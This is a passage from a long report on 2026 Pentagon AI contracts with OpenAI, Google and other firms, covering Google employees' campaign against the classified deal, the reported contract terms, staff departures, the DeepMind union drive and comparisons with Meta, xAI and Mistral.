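The principles on surveillance are broader than the March amendment in one respect, because they cover mass surveillance of any country's people by their own government, not only surveillance of Americans. But they oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and analysis, which could allow a programme that officials had approved and placed under some limits. The March wording is stricter on that point because it bans deliberate monitoring of Americans. The protection for Americans therefore still depends heavily on contract terms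 that outsiders have seen only in part.

In the principles, OpenAI promises to take into account whether human review is real, since busy officers may accept what a system suggests without checking it. It also commits to structuring high-risk work so that qualified government officials can inspect it. In a later announcement, OpenAI said it wanted to help oversight bodies, whose small teams can't keep up by hand with systems that work at machine speed.

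Employees had a larger role in this document than in the February agreement. OpenAI says it held listening sessions across the company and involved staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. It also hired David Kris, a national security lawyer, to help run the process and give his independent judgment. This addressed the complaint about haste from Kalinowski and others. OpenAI has not said what employees asked for in those sessions or whether it changed any wording as a result.

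## Google's classified agreement of 2026 and the staff campaign against it

OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks one day after its employees began signing a public letter on the subject, so they could object only after the deal was made. Google took two months longer, and in that time its employees petitioned their chief scientist, signed the same public letter and filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit. One of them also drafted 25 pages of alternative terms. Google still signed an agreement in late April, on terms that appear looser than OpenAI's.

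The Pentagon already used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, for unclassified work. The new question was whether Google would also supply it for classified networks, where a company normally cannot see what the customer does with its models.

### Turner's plan

The most detailed account of the campaign is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. It traces the campaign to January 2026, when Department of Homeland Security officers shot and killed two people. Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to parts of that department. In February, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use", he turned his attention to military contracts. Press reports confirm the petition, the court brief and the main terms of the final agreement, but the evidence for his dealings with executives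 is largely his own account.

Google had already ignored a large petition about its immigration work, and Turner assumed that its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He didn't think they would care if 100 research engineers resigned. But he believed that AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. If ten of those people resigned, the executives might change their minds, and perhaps one would be enough.

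Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and 30th employee, who helped lead the work on Gemini. Dean had publicly condemned one of the January killings. He had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, as did DeepMind and its founders. Turner reasoned that the pledge would oblige Dean to leave if Google let the Pentagon use Gemini for anything lawful, and that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would concede a lot to keep him. Turner thought a larger group would be riskier, because Google could offer some members big bonuses to stay and the others would then lose confidence in one another.

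The plan depended on whether Pichai would worry more about losing Dean or about angering the government. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would soon show how far it would go to punish a supplier that refused its terms. Turner thought Google might care more about protecting its AI programme than about avoiding retaliation, but nobody outside the company knows whether Pichai ever faced that choice.

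On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Pichai, Demis Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, and none replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March.

### The petition to Dean and the joint open letter

On 26 February, two days after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, Turner posted a message in an internal DeepMind channel urging Google to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising in its large channels, so he wrote to those colleagues privately and asked them to sign a petition to Dean.

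The signatories wanted Google to adopt Anthropic's two red lines by barring the use of Gemini to surveil American citizens or to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported more than 100 signatures. Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two, so the newspaper may have counted earlier. Turner later regretted asking Google to protect only Americans, because he had given up part of what he wanted before any negotiation began.

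The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" appeared the same week. It asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing the Pentagon permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Its organisers said they had no connection with any AI company or political group. They checked that signatories worked at Google or OpenAI, but let them stay anonymous to the public.

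Their argument was more about bargaining than ethics. The Pentagon was negotiating with each company separately, and each feared that the other would give in first. According to the letter, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), that strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". By signing, employees could at least show each other that their position had support in both companies.

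The number of signatures grew quickly. The figures for 28 February come from a blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and the March total comes from Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, late afternoon in California | Over 160 | Over 40 | Over 200 |
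| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| By 10 March | No breakdown | No breakdown | Nearly 900 |

The Google signatories of 28 February were about 0.3 per cent of the workforce of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had nearly 200,000 employees. In 2018, roughly 5 per cent of full-time staff had signed the letter against Project Maven. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees by outside estimates, so at least 0.9 per cent of its staff signed.

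The letter failed in its main aim almost immediately, because OpenAI announced its agreement on the evening of 27 February. From then on, Google's employees were asking their company to refuse something a direct competitor had already accepted.

### Less help from outside

In 2018 more than 90 academics had published a letter supporting Google's protesters. Turner sought similar support at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference in Paris, held the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, and approached two of the field's best-known figures there. One was Yoshua Bengio, who had been among the first to sign the 2018 letter. His office told Turner that he would not make a statement.

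The other was Stuart Russell, who leads the association's steering committee and has campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons for over a decade. By Turner's account, Russell agreed on stage to push for a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised a poll of the members. Neither the poll nor the statement appeared. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration was partly why, though he may not have heard all the reasons, which do not seem to be public.

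### The court brief and its effect on the Pentagon

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Anthropic. The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief, and all the employees signed in a personal capacity. Dean's signature made him the only Google executive known to have taken a public position on the case. Turner says that 18 of the signatories came from Google DeepMind and that he recruited eight of them.

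The employees wrote that Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and weapons were legitimate. They also warned that an effort to "punish one of the leading US AI companies" would damage American competitiveness, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. People could accept the second argument without agreeing with Anthropic's red lines, so those who disagreed about military AI could still sign.

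Turner also sent memos to Google's lawyers asking the company to file a brief of its own. He argued that if the penalty on Anthropic stood, the government could threaten Google with the same penalty in every later negotiation. Google did not file a brief, though Microsoft did.

On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up Maven after the 2018 protest. Some worried that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then withdraw again. A former official who knew about the talks said the employees' brief had added to these concerns because it reminded officials of that protest.

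This is better evidence than a decision that merely follows a protest, because a former official familiar with the customer's thinking described the effect, but that official is unnamed and is the only source. The 2018 protest also explains much of the worry, and the brief might have gone unnoticed at a company that had never dropped a military contract.

The effect was also limited while it lasted. On 10 March, the day after the employees filed, Emil Michael said in an interview that the Pentagon would begin by using Gemini agents on unclassified networks, and "then we'll get to classified and top secret". He was already discussing classified use with Google, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Google and the Pentagon reached an agreement seven weeks later. No one involved has said so, but the officials' worry may even have made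 the terms worse from the employees' point of view, because a customer who fears that a supplier will back out has a reason to insist on terms that give the supplier no say.

### The 25-page proposal

While the talks continued, Turner used vacation days to write a proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon instead. He thought that simply asking Google not to sign a bad deal would produce a deal that only looked better. The proposal had two main parts.

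The first proposal was contract language that would have barred autonomous targeting without human control, and the profiling of people whom the government had no specific reason to investigate. It would have allowed uses such as missile defence, over which Michael and Amodei had fallen out. Turner also proposed audits designed to respect military secrecy.

The second part was a review body inside Google, because the company could otherwise weaken the red lines in a later contract. It would have worked as follows:

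- The chief scientist would choose its seven members, with two seats for Google Cloud, the division that sells to the Pentagon.
- Members would not review their own deals, and a review could delay a contract by at most ten days.
- The body would advise the chief scientist and Pichai in private, and Pichai could overrule it.
- If he did, a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose it.
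- Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches that it had found and the company had not fixed.

The body would therefore have had no veto. Turner was relying on executives being reluctant to overrule it, since their own staff would find out. This would have been a weaker check than the independent board with enforcement powers that Microsoft's employees requested in 2019, but easier for Google to accept. The proposal was also meant to prevent a repeat of 2025, when Google announced its revised principles without mentioning that they no longer banned weapons.

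Turner had specialists in military and surveillance law review the draft, and says they praised it and suggested improvements. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and proposed that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed keen but said he would not hear back for months. Turner pointed out that Hegseth's deadline for "any lawful use" terms was 8 July and offered to fly to London to answer questions. The senior staff never gave him an answer, and Google signed the agreement a few weeks later. No other account of how Google handled the proposal seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the policy staff rejected it, were too busy or knew the talks were too far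 along.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms. Michael had already told Amodei that much milder restrictions were "not workable". The proposal could have affected the Pentagon only if Google had been willing to walk away, and the Pentagon could then have used OpenAI or xAI. Turner responds that an earlier show of independence might have let Google form a common front with OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI had already signed by the time he finished the draft in March. However, Google could have created the review body without the Pentagon's consent, whatever the contract said.

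### The April letter

Turner says senior managers kept assuring him through March that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. In April The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Google was negotiating a deal similar to OpenAI's. On 27 April more than 600 employees, many of them at DeepMind, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse.

They went further than the February signatories, who had asked for two red lines, and wanted Google to reject every classified use of its AI. They argued that this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harms, since otherwise such uses could happen without its knowledge or any power to stop them. News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, a reprint of a Washington Post report, gave as context President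 Trump's threat that month to bomb "every" bridge and power plant in Iran, which experts told the Post would violate international law. A promise of lawful use was less reassuring to employees who doubted that the government would obey the law.

Refusing all classified work would be easier to enforce than a red line, because Google could simply not deliver the model. But it would also block uses that few of the signatories are likely to object to, such as defending secret networks against hackers. Turner did not think it was the right place to draw the line, but he signed because he thought it was better than having no line.

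The letter came too late, because the talks must have been nearly complete when the employees sent it. Reports that Google had signed appeared within about a day. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat on Signal and says that Google never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher who spoke anonymously to Nolan also complained that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating or had signed. The researcher said that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, but that some colleagues did not know it existed.

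### The reported terms

The agreement amended a $200 million contract that Google already had with the Pentagon, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Google has confirmed that the agreement exists but has not published the text. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that the detailed terms come from The Information, which relied on a single anonymous source. A source separately confirmed to Axios that the Pentagon could use Gemini for all lawful purposes, but the exact wording of the other terms is less certain.

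As reported, the agreement has four main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- The contract names two uses, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance at home, that the AI "should not be used for" without "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to veto how the government uses it.
- Google must adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

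The second term uses "should not", which expresses a hope or an expectation, whereas contracts normally create duties with "shall" or "must". Lawyers and other experts told Nolan that the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The reference to human oversight weakens the term further. It resembles the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, which bans no type of autonomous weapon. The reference may also apply to surveillance, in which case the term would discourage only surveillance that nobody supervised.

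The fourth term is more unusual. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, understood it to require Google to remove any technical safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. A filter is often a separate program that checks requests and answers, so Google can change one without retraining Gemini. It is less clear whether the term also covers refusals that Google has trained into the model.

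The table compares these terms with what OpenAI has published. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also relied on reporting by The Information to describe the difference in safeguards.

| Subject | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, as reported in April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance of Americans | The Pentagon must not "intentionally" use the system for it, including with purchased data | The AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
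| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safeguards | OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them on request |
| Evidence | Company published extracts | Anonymous source |

The two contracts differ most on surveillance. If an analyst asked OpenAI's model to rank 40,000 residents of an American city using purchased data, this would probably break the contract. Google's contract contains only a sentence about what should not happen, and if a filter blocked the request, the agency could ask Google to adjust the filter. The contracts are closer on weapons, because OpenAI's binding limit applies only where some other rule already requires human control.

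Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that on the available evidence Google's agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's. Bullock agreed that OpenAI's contract seemed to offer a guarantee on surveillance that Google's lacked, but warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine that guarantee.

Turner says that managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only API access, meaning that its software would send requests to Gemini and receive answers without holding the model. On an ordinary service, the supplier can inspect those requests. Turner guessed that for secret work Google would instead install servers inside the government's isolated system, where the company could inspect nothing. That guess matches how classified networks normally operate.

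The anonymous DeepMind researcher worried more about precedent than about immediate use in weapons, since models like Gemini are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher thought that once companies had supplied today's models with few limits, they would find it hard to impose stricter ones on more capable models later.

### Google's defence

A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The spokesperson said Google remained committed to the "consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That commitment is consistent with the reported contract, but Google presented it as a shared view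 about how people should use AI and did not say it would stop a customer who disagreed.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded to employees on 28 April, according to Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026). Nolan reported that Google told employees in a memo on military partnerships that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. A DeepMind researcher said the memo did not explicitly mention the new agreement.

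On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had other suppliers, and Google would have risked the kind of penalty that Anthropic was then fighting in court. Refusing would probably have hurt Google much more than the Pentagon, but that doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker terms on surveillance than OpenAI had obtained eight weeks earlier.

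Hassabis told employees, as he had publicly in 2025, that the company's principles had not changed. Google still promised to weigh benefits against risks, but the revision he announced in 2025 had removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. On his last day at Google, Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

Turner also made the more practical objection that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of each use. Google says it takes on work when the likely benefits substantially outweigh the harms, but under an "any lawful use" agreement it does not know what the work will be. It can weigh only the general value of supplying the Pentagon.

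The two men also disagreed about what makes a company keep its promises. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but had come to prefer "creating real trust" and taking part in difficult decisions. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replied that an executive faces the same pressures as a board, with shares in the company, friendships to protect and less obligation to explain himself. He concluded from the April terms that Hassabis's involvement had achieved very little, though he accepted that Hassabis might have prevented something worse.

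### The drone contest

On 28 April, as news of the agreement spread, Bloomberg reported that Google had pulled out of another military project. The Pentagon had offered $100 million in prizes for technology to control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it would not continue. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records Bloomberg reviewed (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026)).

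Google gave the government a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that a spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on "initiatives where our models are most effective". Both reasons may be true, but a company hoping to sell more to the Pentagon would also avoid telling it that ethics reviewers had objected.

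Google withdrew 15 days before the petition to Dean and the open letter, so the 2026 campaign cannot have caused the withdrawal. The memory of 2018 may have influenced the reviewers, but there is no reporting that it did. As Turner acknowledged, the withdrawal shows that Google could still turn down military work for ethical reasons a year after it removed its ban on weapons.

Google's reviewers could assess the contest because it was for a specific product. Under the April agreement, the Pentagon can use Gemini on a similar problem without telling Google, so the reviewers may have nothing to assess. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also passed the first round, so the Pentagon did not depend on Google for this project either.

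Anthropic also entered the contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). It submitted its proposal while defending its ban on fully autonomous weapons. Drones that obey spoken orders might still leave the decision to attack with a person, so the bid did not necessarily violate that ban. But Google's reviewers seem to have been more cautious about this project than Anthropic was.

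### Departures from June to October

Turner left on 9 June and did not take a job at another AI company. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement. This was René Mayrhofer, a director working on Android security, who said that "management has lost its moral compass". About a dozen employees had resigned over Maven in 2018 before Google decided to let that contract expire, whereas the known resignations in 2026 came after Google had signed.

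Turner argued that Dean, Hassabis and the other Google employees who had signed the 2018 pledge should explain how staying at Google was consistent with it, say they no longer held to it, or leave. They could argue that a supplier of a general-purpose model does not "support" autonomous weapons merely because its contract fails to rule them out. Turner replied that the Pentagon openly wants such weapons, and that Google had agreed not to restrict how the Pentagon uses the model.

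In early August Dean left Google. He did not cite the Pentagon agreement, and no public evidence connects it to his departure. Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that his reasons were unknown.

Turner had earlier guessed that Dean never threatened to resign, because he would have expected such a threat to win at least some binding terms. But the Pentagon was refusing binding limits on principle, so Google could have signed even if Dean had threatened to leave. Dean's departure three months later does not settle the question, so nobody outside Google knows whether Turner's plan failed because Dean did not try it or because it did not work.

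More people left in the autumn. The BBC reported on 21 October that it had spoken to several people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) described two of them in detail in its account of the BBC's report.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She began to have doubts when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped working the day after the April agreement became public and used sick leave and holiday to stay away. When she resigned in October, she wrote to colleagues urging them to "stay human". By then her objections went beyond military work, and she told them that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society overall.

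Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had left Google earlier that month. He told the BBC that the company seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI, and seemed to know little about it. He thought Google's governance was too weak for military deployments or for building artificial superintelligence safely. He and Liguori both cited Google's military work, though neither left over the April agreement alone.

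Google told the BBC that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including its acceptable use policy and AI principles. It said that employees have safe ways to raise concerns and that its policies forbid retaliation. Liguori described colleagues who were afraid to speak because it might harm their careers. She said that, in principle, her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November other DeepMind employees objected to such agreements. These restrictions make it hard to tell how many people have left over military work, because some may have said nothing.

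Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, thought employees had less power in 2026 partly because technology companies had been cutting jobs and hoped AI would replace some engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces made organising harder, but hoped staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to win more openness from Google's leaders.

### The union at DeepMind

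DeepMind's London employees had been trying to unionise since 2025, and the April agreement gave them a new reason to do so. In early May the Communication Workers Union announced that 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind had backed a bid for recognition, Fortune (2026) reported. The employees wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI. The 98 per cent figure covers only union members, so it does not show how the rest of the laboratory felt.

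The employees and two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, then asked Google to recognise the unions voluntarily. John Chadfield, a national officer of the Communication Workers Union, said that management "refused to come to the table" and left the matter to its human resources staff. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

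On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that handles such disputes. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in Wired, said the unions wanted the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Google would have to respect the result. Ten days earlier, Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) had reported that Google would let a different union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

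By 1 December the organisers were preparing for a vote among about 1,200 employees in London, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Bot Mutiny put the number who would qualify at roughly 1,000. Two organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted an agreement that would let employees refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on projects such as technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

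A right to refuse work would not cancel the Pentagon agreement, but it would protect individual employees who objected to a task. It might be hard to apply to Gemini, since an engineer who improves the model for every customer also improves it for the Pentagon. Winning the ballot would not guarantee this right. When a union in Britain gains recognition through the committee, the law requires the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, so the employees would still have to persuade Google to discuss what they can refuse to build.

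## Companies that loosened terms with little recorded staff opposition

Meta, xAI and several newer military suppliers opened their models to the Pentagon with little or no publicly known dissent from staff, while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI faced open objections from employees. If companies with little visible staff opposition moved in the same direction at about the same time, protest probably shaped the industry's rules less than its organisers hoped. The comparison is rough because the companies in the first group sell different things from those in the second and disclose even less about their contracts.

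### Meta's exemption

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. Under the *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model for activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". The first examples listed are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything covered by American arms-export rules.

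Meta had almost no means of enforcing this, because once someone has downloaded a model, Meta cannot see what they ask it or take it back. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a tool on Llama for possible military use. The report, carried in Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), rested partly on a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the army. The developers of the tool, ChatBIT, had used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). Meta answered that China's government had no permission to use Llama for military purposes. It also called the role of one outdated version irrelevant, Fortune (2024) reported.

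Three days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that US agencies working on defence and national security, and companies supporting them, could use Llama. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of the work was mundane, such as Oracle's tool for summarising aircraft maintenance documents. But Scale AI, a data company, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to combat.

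Meta had probably decided on the exemption before the Reuters report, though the report may have hurried the announcement. Meta could hardly have recruited 14 partners in the weekend between the two, and Clegg described several of them as already using the model. The Chinese case helped Meta's argument, since Clegg wrote that China was racing to develop its own open models and that American ones should become the world standard. The licence's ban had not stopped researchers tied to a foreign army, but American contractors with lawyers would have had to take it seriously, and Meta now exempted them.

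AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) argued that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. But a licence binds the people who accept it, and its owner can exempt anyone it likes. A better complaint is that Meta didn't change the wording. The policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, has the same clause banning military use, according to ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences. Someone who read only that policy would conclude that no army may use the model. Unlike OpenAI and Google, which deleted their bans, Meta kept its ban and made exceptions for selected governments.

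Meta soon widened the exceptions and made Llama available to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

Clegg's announcement set no firm limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance. He wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for using it ethically and in line with international law. Google's employees had rejected that division of responsibility in their letter about Maven, but no comparable letter from Meta's staff seems to have become public.

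Meta's exemption came ten months after OpenAI deleted its ban on military use and three months before Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Meta and Google therefore loosened their rules at about the same time, although Google had a long history of protest over military AI and Meta had no known protest. Google's ban had been narrower than Meta's clause, which covered all military use.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, had fewer military restrictions to loosen. In 2025, its acceptable use policy singled out biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, but it does not seem to have had a general ban on military use like Meta's.

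xAI was one of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that September that its product gave "misinformation and offensive, antisemitic responses", DefenseScoop reported. The Pentagon went further with xAI anyway. By 23 February 2026 the two had agreed on using Grok in classified systems, according to an Axios report that Warren (2026) cited in a letter to Hegseth.

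Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum the next day. xAI's agreement let him say more credibly that the Pentagon had other suppliers. Grok may have been more useful to him as a bargaining point than as a replacement for Claude. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites reports that the department had ignored concerns about Grok from several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. In May, the New York Times named ChatGPT and Gemini as the models the Pentagon wanted to use in place of Claude.

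Little is known about xAI's terms beyond the "any lawful use" clause. The papers that The Intercept obtained did not include xAI's classified contract, and the company did not comment on them. Musk had signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Nothing public shows that he asked for a limit on such weapons in the contract, or that anyone at xAI urged him to.

### Mistral

Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of language models, is a different kind of comparison because it has released many of its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what they are used for. An army can run those models without asking Mistral, whatever rules the company sets for its paid services.

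Mistral has also sought defence work directly. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives access to Mistral's models and software to the armed services and to public research bodies attached to the ministry. The detailed terms do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they limit targeting or surveillance.

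No organised objection from Mistral's staff seems to have become public either. Mistral presents itself as a way for Europe to avoid depending on American technology, and people who dislike working for governments may never have applied. If so, Mistral's culture would differ from that of other companies, but its current staff might still object to some military uses.

### The eight agreements of 1 May 2026

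On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, including those for secret data and for the most highly classified work. The agreements were with SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, and with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and gives no other contract terms.

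The agreements were less final than the announcement suggested. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying.

The eight companies also had very different roles:

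- **Model developers:** OpenAI, Google and SpaceX supply models that the Pentagon had already arranged to use. OpenAI said that its agreement was the one it had announced earlier in the year.
- **Cloud companies:** Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly run other firms' models. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much. Oracle (2026) described its own as being for "lawful use".
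- **Newcomers:** Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and the start-up Reflection were new to classified work. Both develop open models, but Reflection had not yet released one to the public when Warren wrote in July.

*Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes the cloud agreements as less important than those with OpenAI and Google, because the developers' terms would determine how the military uses the models. Counting all eight companies that accepted "any lawful use" therefore exaggerates how many gave up a limit, since a firm that rents out computers may never have limited how the military used someone else's model.

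People briefed on the talks told the Times that at least some companies had received safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted on drones and surveillance. *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026) described one such agreement, citing an unnamed person who knew its terms. The agreement reportedly called for people to oversee missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required that the tools be used in ways consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties.

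Both provisions are weaker than they sound. The Constitution binds the Pentagon with or without a contract, and the argument over purchased data was about surveillance that the government considers constitutional. The word "should" is as weak here as in Google's reported terms. If a company with quiet staff obtained this language, a protest wasn't necessary to get it. But Finley and O'Brien did not name the company, and if it was Google or OpenAI, the agreement is not evidence about companies with quiet staff.

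Emil Michael told CNBC that day it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Times reported that defence officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to accept the clause. But intelligence analysts still depended on Claude in May, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems.

### What senators asked, and what they received

Since 2025, Democratic senators have repeatedly asked for the contracts or details of them. The table lists their main requests. The March dates come from *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) and *Sen. Warren Presses Hegseth on Anthropic Dispute* (MeriTalk).

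| Sent | From | To | Main subject | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Warren | Hegseth | xAI's contract | 24 September |
| March 2026 | Warren | Hegseth and OpenAI | The penalty on Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement | 6 April |
| 25 March 2026 | Six senators | xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft | Limits on use, and how companies would handle misuse | 3 April |
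| 6 July 2026 | Warren | Hegseth, and the May companies except OpenAI | The full contracts | 20 July |

The six senators asked when a company would accept an unlawful use of its product, and whether its contract stopped it from telling Congress about such a use. They also asked whether its usage policy gave it any special ability to "control, oversee, second-guess, impede, or intervene in" military decisions. The government was accusing Anthropic of wanting that power. If the other suppliers had answered that their policies didn't give it to them, they would have helped Anthropic's case.

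In July Warren (2026) asked the companies what their cleared staff could see of the military's queries, and whether a company could stop a use that its safety researchers thought had crossed a red line. She asked Hegseth whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language that it refused to offer Anthropic. Honest answers to those last two questions would show whether the companies with vocal employees ended up with stricter limits than the rest.

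The senators have received little information they could make public. Warren told Hegseth that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the department had given no details beyond "lawful operational use". She told the companies in a letter that neither they nor the department had made the full contracts available. No reply to the July letters seems to be public, though a company may have answered privately or through classified channels. Senators in the minority have little power to force an answer.

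In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who had signed the March letters, introduced a bill that would add reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that these companies would have to tell the department about model thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

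The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers from these reports, but Congress, the public and the companies' employees would not learn how the Pentagon uses the models, which is what the senators had asked.

### Why silence is weak evidence of consent

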